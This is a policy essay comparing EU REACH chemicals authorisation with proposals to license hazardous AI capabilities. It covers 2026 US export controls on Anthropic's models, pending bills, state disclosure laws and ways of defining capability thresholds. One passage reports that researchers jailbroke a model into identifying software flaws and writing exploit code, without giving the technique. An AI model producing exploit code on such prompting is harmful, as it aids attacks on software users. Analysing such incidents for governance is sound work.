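# Licensing hazardous AI capabilities on the model of EU chemicals authorisation

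## How a prohibited-unless-authorised rule works

A prohibited-unless-authorised rule bans an activity for everyone except applicants who show that their own case justifies an exception. Most countries control the sale of medicines and the running of nuclear plants this way. The European Union (EU) also applies the rule to some industrial chemicals under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). A company that wants to keep using a listed carcinogen after a set date must apply, submit evidence and obtain a decision from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A government could apply the same kind of rule to dangerous abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

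### Four ways to control a hazard

Under liability rules, people can act without an official's approval but must pay for any harm they cause. This system costs little to run, but the victim usually has to show who caused the injury, which is hard when a cancer appears twenty years after exposure. A company also cannot fully compensate victims if the damage exceeds what it owns.

Under a notification rule, a company tells an authority what it plans to do and may then do it. REACH registration comes close to this. Manufacturers and importers must submit safety data on each substance before they can sell it, on the principle of "no data, no market". The authority learns which substances are on the market without having to approve them.

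A restriction is a general rule that bans or limits a substance for everyone, with any exceptions written into the rule itself, so nobody applies for permission. Under Article 68 of REACH, the EU can adopt one when a substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the Union. The EU's chemicals agency or a member state prepares the file that makes this case. Total bans are also restrictions. In the preamble to REACH, the European Parliament and Council observed that inviting applications would be pointless if no use of a substance could ever qualify.

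A licence, called an authorisation under REACH, permits a named holder to do a described thing, on conditions and for a limited time, while the ban stays in place for others. In a typical notice, the European Commission (2026) names the Portuguese plastics company Doureca as the holder and lists two permitted uses of chromium trioxide in electroplating for the car industry, an expiry date of 1 July 2030 and the legal ground for the decision. A competitor with an identical plating bath would need its own licence, or a supplier whose licence covered its use.

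Licensing is probably the most laborious of the four, because somebody has to examine every applicant. The Commission itself has cooled on it. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed an inquiry into the procedure in June 2025, the Commission considers authorisation too burdensome, especially for substances with many uses. It now adds substances to the list more cautiously and turns more often to restrictions. (The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions.)

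### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose nobody can establish how much hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen, the workers in a plating shop inhale. If the authority can act only by imposing a restriction, the shop carries on, because the authority has to show an unacceptable risk and cannot. With the same evidence, a shop that needs a licence has to stop, because it cannot show that it meets the conditions.

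The EU courts read REACH as placing the burden of proof on the applicant. According to case law quoted in the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the applicant "bears the risk of any impossibility of establishing" that it meets the conditions. The Commission may accept only negligible uncertainty in what the applicant submits. This limit on uncertainty is a standard of proof, which is separate from the burden. If a law put the burden on the applicant but set a low standard, the burden would change few outcomes.

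Before the ban can apply, a public authority must establish that the substance has one of the properties in Article 57 of REACH, such as causing cancer, or persisting and accumulating in living things. The burden of proof then moves to the company, which has to make the case for its own use of the substance. That burden matters much less if the ban does not apply while the decision is pending. REACH allows companies that apply in time to continue their use until the Commission decides, so an applicant with a weak case benefits from a slow decision.

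### The bodies that decide

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) receives the applications and runs the scientific part of the procedure through two expert committees. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) examines how dangerous the use is and whether the applicant's protective measures work. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) examines what society would gain or lose from a refusal, and whether alternatives exist. Member states nominate candidates for the committees, and ECHA's management board appoints one or two from each nominating state for renewable three-year terms. Under Article 85, governments may not give members instructions incompatible with their tasks or independence. If a committee cannot reach consensus, the majority's position becomes its opinion, and ECHA also publishes the minority position with its reasons.

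These opinions are advisory, and the Commission makes the decision. Two of its departments, DG ENV (environment) and DG GROW (industry and the internal market), draft it jointly. The Commission acknowledged to the European Ombudsman that this arrangement is unusual and requires internal discussion. The REACH Committee, made up of member state representatives, must then approve the draft before the Commission can adopt it. Member states handle enforcement, each inspecting its own companies and setting its own penalties.

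### One application, from listing to review

Listing takes two decisions. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, first makes the case in a file that a substance meets the criteria in Article 57. The other member states and ECHA have 60 days to comment. If nobody comments, ECHA places the substance on a candidate list as a substance of very high concern. If anyone comments, a committee of member-state representatives within ECHA has 30 days to reach unanimous agreement. If the committee fails to agree, the matter goes to the Commission.

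The ban applies only to substances on the Authorisation List, which is Annex XIV of the regulation. ECHA recommends substances from the candidate list, and the Commission decides with the REACH Committee which ones to add. Priority normally goes to substances that persist and accumulate in living things, have widely dispersed uses or sell in high volumes. Under Article 58(3), the Commission must also take account of ECHA's capacity to handle the resulting applications when it decides how many substances to add.

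Each entry has two dates, which ECHA explains on its page *Recommendation for inclusion in the Authorisation List*. From the sunset date, nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation, unless the use is exempt. The latest application date is at least 18 months earlier, and a company that applies by then may continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. A company that applies later can still get an authorisation, but it may not continue past the sunset date while it waits. An entry may exempt particular uses where other EU law already properly controls the risk, and Article 56(3) exempts scientific research.

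The case of Sarrel and Sarreliber illustrates the rest of the sequence. These two related applicants, with one site each, use chromium trioxide to etch plastic parts before coating them with metal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.1.2025 partially granting an authorisation* (2025) describes their application and how the Commission dealt with it. The table compares the time limits in the regulation with the dates in their case.

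| Step | Time limit in the regulation | Sarrel and Sarreliber |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies to ECHA | None as such; at least 18 months before the sunset date to secure continued use (Article 58) | 9 November 2021 |
| RAC and SEAC give draft opinions | 10 months from receipt (Article 64(1)) | – |
| Applicant comments, if it wishes | 2 months from receipt of the drafts (Article 64(5)) | – |
| RAC and SEAC adopt final opinions | 2 months from receipt of the comments, then 15 days to send them (Article 64(5)) | Commission received them on 23 February 2023 |
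| Commission prepares a draft decision | 3 months from receipt of the opinions (Article 64(8)) | – |
| REACH Committee votes, Commission adopts | No limit in Article 64 | 24 January 2025 |
| Holder files a review report | 18 months before the review period ends (Article 61) | Due by 30 June 2027 |
| Review period ends | Set case by case (Article 60(8)) | 31 December 2028 |

The dossier is the applicant's evidence and argument. Under Article 62 it must contain a chemical safety report, which describes the risks and the measures against them, and an analysis of alternatives. If that analysis shows suitable alternatives are available, the applicant must add a substitution plan, which is a commitment to switch to one of them, with a timetable. A socio-economic analysis is formally optional.

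Article 60 of REACH, the EU chemicals regulation, sets out two routes to authorisation. The European Commission must grant an authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. Otherwise, it may grant one only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) could not determine a safe level of exposure for chromium trioxide, so the applicants Sarrel and Sarreliber could not use the first route.

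While the committees work, ECHA publishes broad information about the use so that outsiders, including makers of rival technologies, can submit information on alternatives. In this case, RAC found the protective measures appropriate and effective, with moderate concerns about workers handling solid chromium trioxide by hand and about the lack of continuous checks on the ventilation. SEAC concluded that refusing authorisation would cost society more than the monetary value of the health risk. It found no technically feasible alternative and recommended a review period of eight years.

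The Commission followed most of this advice, but not all of it. For at least one of the three plastics concerned, it found workable alternatives already on sale in the EU, citing a minority position within SEAC on another company's application for the same use. It accepted that the alternatives did not yet suit these two applicants and that the applicants had met their burden of proof. But it cut the review period to just under four years, because growing evidence on substitution suggested that they could switch faster. It also limited the licence to car parts, after the applicants clarified that they needed nothing more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), an April 2026 draft for two German plating firms, similarly replaces the firms' description of the use, which the Commission judged very broad, with a list of specific applications.

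An authorisation comes with duties. Sarrel and Sarreliber had a year to study whether they could automate the riskiest tasks, and they must act on the result. They must also measure their workers' exposure at least once a year. The authorisation lapses at the end of 2028 unless they submit a review report on time. If they do, it stays valid until the Commission decides on the renewal, even if that is after 2028. The Commission can reopen an authorisation earlier if circumstances change or new substitutes appear, and can suspend it if there is a serious and immediate risk.

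Companies and regulators will probably work with these articles for some years. In April 2026 the Commission indicated that it would not pursue its planned legislative revision in the current mandate, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers. The Commission intends to make smaller changes through the committee of member states instead.

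### What a licence for AI could cover

A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. Finding and exploiting software flaws at scale is one example, and guiding an untrained person through the production of a dangerous pathogen would be another. A model usually acquires such abilities during training, when it learns from data, rather than having developers add them one at a time. Developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards, so what an applicant could prove depends on whether the model has been trained and tested. A government could require the licence at any of three points.

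The rule could require a licence for training, which the developer would apply for before training starts. The regulator would then have to judge a model that does not yet exist, using forecasts of its abilities and plans for keeping it secure. REACH authorisation offers little precedent for this because Article 56 covers selling a substance for a use and using it, but not manufacture as such. A restriction under Article 67 can also cover manufacture.

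A regulator could require a licence to release a model. The developer would apply with a finished model and test results, much as a chemical company applies with a substance whose properties are on record. If the licence ended, a developer that runs the model on its own computers could cut off its customers. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and modify, the regulator could still withdraw the licence, but the copies would remain in use.

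Or it could license access, giving a particular user, say a security company looking for flaws in its clients' software, permission to use a capability for a stated purpose. This is closest to what Sarrel holds. Under REACH, either the supplier or the customer can apply. A supplier can obtain an authorisation that covers its customers' use, in which case each customer must notify ECHA within three months of the first delivery. Or the customer can obtain its own authorisation, and its immediate supplier may then sell to it for that use. An AI developer could likewise apply on behalf of a class of users and hold them to the conditions, or leave each user to apply itself.

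A government could combine these licences, for instance by requiring no licence for training but licensing both release and access. The choice determines who has to apply, what evidence exists when the decision is made, and what a refusal can still prevent. Refusing to license training can stop a model from being created, while refusing one user access leaves the model running for everyone else. The question is which steps of the REACH procedure, from listing to the review report, would work for AI at each of these points, and which would fail or repeat the failures they have had with chemicals.

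## AI access controls and licensing proposals so far

In June 2026 the United States government began to require a licence for foreign access to two AI models. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI, and ten days earlier President Donald Trump had signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. The other precedents for an AI licence modelled on REACH are AI companies' own access schemes and a group of laws that mostly require developers to disclose information.

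### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

In April the American AI developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and restricted its release. The model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe", which would have put the burden of proof on developers. Trump was due to sign a broad version of an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it. He disliked certain aspects of it, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

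The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, calls for a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

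A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.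 Any access licence would meet the same difficulty, because a developer that cannot tell licensed users from others has to cut off everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the letter broke with past practice in two ways. The department had not previously treated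 a model itself, as distinct from its trained parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

Reports differ on whether the letter gave reasons. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald), a Reuters story, says that he cited the danger of foreign military use. Both are probably right, because the letter named the legal risk but not the facts behind it. Anthropic says that it received only verbal evidence.

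That evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government had published no assessment, so outsiders had nothing to compare these accounts with.

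### How the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days and ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and kept the right to change the scope later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained subject to the controls for four more days.

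On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exports and transfers no longer needed a licence. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organisations.

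Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserves the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore lacks the certainty that Sarrel has under REACH about when its permission ends and how to renew it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, defended the procedure before a House committee. He explained that, unlike a licence application, an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Officials could therefore impose the licence requirement with fewer checks than they would have needed to grant a licence.

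OpenAI went through a similar process without a public order. On 26 June it limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes both statements and treats the clearance as de facto government approval. Kessler's testimony gives that reading some support. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

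*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism for it.

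### Bills in Congress

Two bills from July 2026 would each introduce different parts of a licensing system without requiring a licence. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power resembles the emergency suspension of a REACH authorisation, but the company would not have needed an authorisation beforehand.

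In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The final wording would determine who bears the burden of proof. If the government has to show that a model is unsafe, the power works like a REACH restriction.

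Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The REACH equivalent would be a total restriction, with no licences to apply for. At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

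### Access run by companies

AI companies already decide who may use some hazardous capabilities. Anthropic does this partly by offering one model as two products, Fable and Mythos. Fable users get the model's general abilities, but classifiers block requests that look like hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary of what is blocked still can't reach anything dangerous. Defenders who need the blocked abilities have to get access to Mythos.

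At first Anthropic chose the Mythos partners. After the June controls the government also had a say, and the first organisations to regain access were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic described the change but published no selection criteria or procedure for challenging a refusal. When it announced Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, asked individuals to verify their identity and let companies request access for their teams.

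These schemes work like a supplier's authorisation under REACH, except that the supplier is also the regulator. The company writes the conditions, judges the applicant and loses a sale if it refuses. Because access is a commercial contract, a security firm that is turned down has no statutory right to reasons or an appeal. The firm can try a competitor, which may be less strict.

A company's control over its model also depends on where the model runs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an example from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic's contracts with the department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but according to the order, the company could not see how the department used its models, enforce those limits technically, or alter or shut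 down a model after delivering it. A regulator that withdrew such a customer's licence would have to act against the customer, because the supplier could not shut the model down.

### Disclosure laws, and China's exception

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models, but none of these laws requires developers to get permission in advance. All three require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophic harm and take steps to reduce it. The laws differ mainly in their reporting and audit requirements.

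California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but dropped it, and the state bills that became law were the moderate ones that mirrored existing industry practice. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, whose most controversial provisions included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

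Unlike the EU's chemicals authorisation system, its 2024 AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without the Commission's approval. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must notify the Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later restrict a model or order its recall. Certain high-risk systems must also pass a conformity check before they go on sale, though in most cases the provider carries out the check itself.

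China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing is formally a notification, but in practice it works as a licence to release, because the company waits for the regulator to accept it before launching. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, so it offers little guidance on how to examine a model's ability to write attack code.

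### Earlier proposals for AI licences

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, including OpenAI. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers cannot reliably predict dangerous capabilities, and cannot easily prevent misuse after release or stop a model from spreading. It proposed safety standards, powers to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing. The strongest enforcement measure it considered was requiring a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one. The laws in California and New York contain versions of the standards and the reporting requirements but do not require a licence.

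In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or use AI in risky settings such as facial recognition. The body could also have audited applicants. Congress did not enact the framework. Three years later, the same senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

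*Certified Safe* (2024), a report by Cole Salvador, proposed an approval scheme modelled on those for drugs and aircraft. The largest projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador acknowledged difficulties, including specifying the criteria for readiness and finding experiments that could reliably test whether a model meets them. In *A Narrow Path*, published the same year, the campaign group ControlAI instead proposed separate licences for training a powerful model, running a large data centre and building an application that greatly extends an approved model's abilities. No legislature has adopted either scheme.

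### The controls compared

The table sets REACH beside the two federal controls of 2026 and one of the state laws.

| | REACH authorisation | June 2026 export controls | Voluntary framework | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in the regulation | None for imposing, lifting or reimposing them | No; the tests are classified | Yes, in the statute |
| Who bears the burden | Authority for the listing, then the applicant for its own use | In practice Anthropic, which had to satisfy the Commerce Department | NSA director decides which models are covered | State must show a breach |
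| Deadline | 12 months or so for expert opinions; none for the final vote | About 90 minutes for Anthropic to comply; none for the government | Government access for up to 30 days | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Reasons given | In the decision | Legal grounds, without the technical evidence | Assessments shared with developers "as appropriate" | In court, if the state sues |
| Appeal | EU courts | None in the letters | No enforceable rights under the order | State courts |
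| Expiry | Date set for each holder | None; withdrawn after 18 days | None in the order | No permission to expire |

The export controls came closest to a licence, since they stopped a named company from supplying a named product. But they had the fewest of the features that let a REACH applicant plan, argue its case or challenge the result.

### Objections to executive discretion

Critics fear that a government able to approve or block each model will use the power for its own ends. In one hypothetical case from the Center for American Progress, an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. In another, the administration holds back one company's release while letting a competitor in which the president has invested go ahead. If the rules were secret, outsiders would have trouble detecting either one.

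The government argues that the danger was real and that officials assessed it. Kessler denied that the June letter was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of the risks. Mayer Brown also finds a factual basis in the public record for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

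There is also a fair argument for keeping some of the tests secret, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the procedure, so a government can classify its test questions and still publish who decides, how long they have to decide, how they choose trusted partners and where a company can appeal. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

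A statute would still leave some discretion. The European Commission, for example, shortened Sarrel's review period, but it had to explain why, and Sarrel could have challenged the decision in court.

### Due process and free speech

American due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government takes away something the company has a legal right to. The leading recent ruling on an AI company concerns a measure separate from the export controls. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration designated it a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these actions violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of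 due process and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

The government's main technical worry was that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this, and the court found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked. The law required the government to disclose the unclassified material it relied on and to let Anthropic respond in writing. Jailbreak findings seem just as easy to misread, because their importance depends on what weaker models can already do.

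Officials reply that there may not be time for a hearing when a model is dangerous. The court accepted that urgency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards, but it found no urgency in that case. A licence for release avoids most of the conflict, because the developer makes its case before anyone depends on the model. Emergency suspension is harder, but a law could allow it for a short fixed period and require a hearing before any extension.

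Courts may be less able to correct mistakes in export control. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, so challengers must rely on narrower claims, such as that officials exceeded their powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Fable 5, made that claim among others in a lawsuit asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported the suit in June, a week before the government withdrew the controls. In the supply-chain dispute, a narrower case under a different rule was still before the federal appeals court in Washington at the end of August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

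One free-speech objection to licensing is that officials can use a discretionary licence to retaliate against a critic. The district court found that the supply-chain designation was retaliation against Anthropic, partly because the defence secretary had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a national security risk. The usual reply is that a licensing law with published criteria and written reasons makes retaliation easier to prove. The case supports this reply, since the judge could compare the official justification with the administrative record.

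The other form of the objection is that publishing a model is speech, so requiring a licence to release one is censorship in advance. A federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It held that export licensing of encryption source code was unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion and the scheme lacked firm deadlines and judicial review. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent. Defenders of licensing answer that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate without regard to any ideas the code expresses. This reply is stronger for paid access to a model on a company's own computers than for an open-weight release, which is closer to ordinary publication. The panel's complaints were largely about procedure, and a licensing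 scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would address most of them.

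## Deciding which capabilities need a licence

Under REACH, companies need authorisation for a substance only after the European Commission has put it on the Authorisation List. The choice of substances therefore determines how many companies apply and how much work the authorities take on. An AI regulator would have to make a similar choice about capabilities, which are harder to define and test than the properties of a chemical.

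### How a substance gets listed

Article 57 describes six kinds of substance that can qualify. Three are substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, if the evidence puts them in the top category of the EU's classification law. Two are substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and REACH defines both by numerical limits. For example, a substance counts as bioaccumulative if its concentration in an aquatic animal is more than 2,000 times that in the surrounding water. The sixth kind is open-ended and covers any other substance whose probable serious effects give rise to an "equivalent level of concern". Authorities have used it for chemicals that disrupt hormones.

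All six criteria describe a hazard, meaning the harm a substance can do. Risk also depends on how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. An authority can identify a substance of very high concern without showing that anyone has inhaled a dangerous amount. Authorities mostly leave questions about exposure until a company applies for authorisation.

Identification puts the substance on the candidate list, which had 250 entries in June 2025 by ECHA's count. Listing has consequences even without a ban. For instance, a company that supplies an article containing more than 0.1% of the substance by weight must tell its business customers. In *Assessment of the Authorisation Process under REACH*, a report for the German Environment Agency, Wirth, Reihlen and colleagues (2021) concluded that both lists push companies to phase substances out, although the size of the effect is very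 difficult to measure.

ECHA then ranks the candidates by giving them up to 15 points each for their hazardous properties, the volume used in ways that would need authorisation, and how widely those uses disperse them. Consumer use scores higher than use at a few industrial sites. ECHA publishes a draft recommendation, and anyone can comment for three months, particularly on uses that should be exempt. The Commission makes the final choice with the REACH Committee. The Authorisation List reached 59 entries in April 2022, when the Commission added five.

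The early substances took between two and three years to move from the Candidate List to the Authorisation List. Chromium trioxide, the plating chemical that Sarrel uses, became a candidate in December 2010 and joined the Authorisation List in April 2013, with a sunset date in September 2017. Later additions have taken longer. Tetraethyllead, a fuel additive, became a candidate in December 2012 and joined the Authorisation List in April 2022.

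### Why the Commission hesitates

ECHA ranks substances higher if they have large volumes and many users, and these are likely to bring in the most applications. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that neither it nor ECHA had the capacity to handle the "huge influx" of applications it had received. It blamed the listing of substances with widespread uses across many industries. By contrast, Wirth and colleagues counted 22 substances, out of 54 then on the list, that had attracted few applications or none. Companies may have found some of these easy to replace, in which case listing worked with almost no administrative work. But a ban achieves little if hardly anyone used the substance in the first place.

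The Ombudsman objected to the Commission's shift from listing substances towards restrictions. She argued that the Commission should not avoid adding substances for reasons of "administrative efficiency or expediency", because the list is important for controlling dangerous chemicals. She also thought the effects of relying on restrictions were too uncertain to make it a satisfactory answer to the delays. Her objection seems right, although Article 58(3) does allow the Commission to add substances slowly to suit ECHA's capacity. That is different from giving up on the list because applications are a burden.

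An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a single broad entry. An entry for "advanced programming ability" would cover most commercial models and millions of their users, so the regulator would have to either process the applications or exempt nearly everyone.

### Where to draw the line for AI

Laws and company policies already distinguish between AI models in several ways, most commonly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

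A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it is one of the few measures that could trigger a licence for training. But it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming greater capability would come from larger training runs just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

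That figure includes training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, exceed California's threshold. The threshold may therefore still catch the most dangerous models, but it would miss many capable ones, and developers can aim to stay just below it.

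A regulator could instead measure the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's own safety policy, rates a model's cyber risk as "High" if, among other things, the model automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. This criterion covers a small model that is unusually good at hacking and excludes a large one that isn't. But somebody has to decide which vulnerabilities are operationally relevant and how much of the work a model must do alone. The White House order of June 2026 leaves such decisions to the director of the National Security Agency, whose tests are classified, so a developer can't work out the threshold in advance.

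New York's RAISE Act places its main duties on companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Regulating the company as a whole suits duties such as securing computers and reporting incidents, which should also cover models it uses only internally. A revenue test is much less useful for deciding who needs a licence for a hazardous capability, because it misses a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model to write attack code and a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet.

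Some rules name forbidden behaviour. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, whatever the size of the model or company. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of scientists meeting in Beijing, proposed a similar red line, under which no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Companies can see in advance what such a list forbids, but the list misses anything its drafters did not foresee. The Beijing red line also depends on an outcome, so a regulator that wants to refuse a licence before that harm occurs needs a test that predicts it.

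The remaining approach defines dangerous models by comparison with the best ones. Under the EU's AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition keeps up with progress without new legislation, but it stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that can break into hospital networks is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one, as chromium trioxide is after chemists discover a worse carcinogen. A developer also may not know how its model compares with models its competitors have kept private.

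A regulator could combine these thresholds. Because compute is easy to check, the regulator could use it to decide which models must take a capability test, then require a licence only for those that reach the capability threshold. Smaller models that seem suspiciously capable would have to be selected for testing in some other way.

### The perplexity proposal

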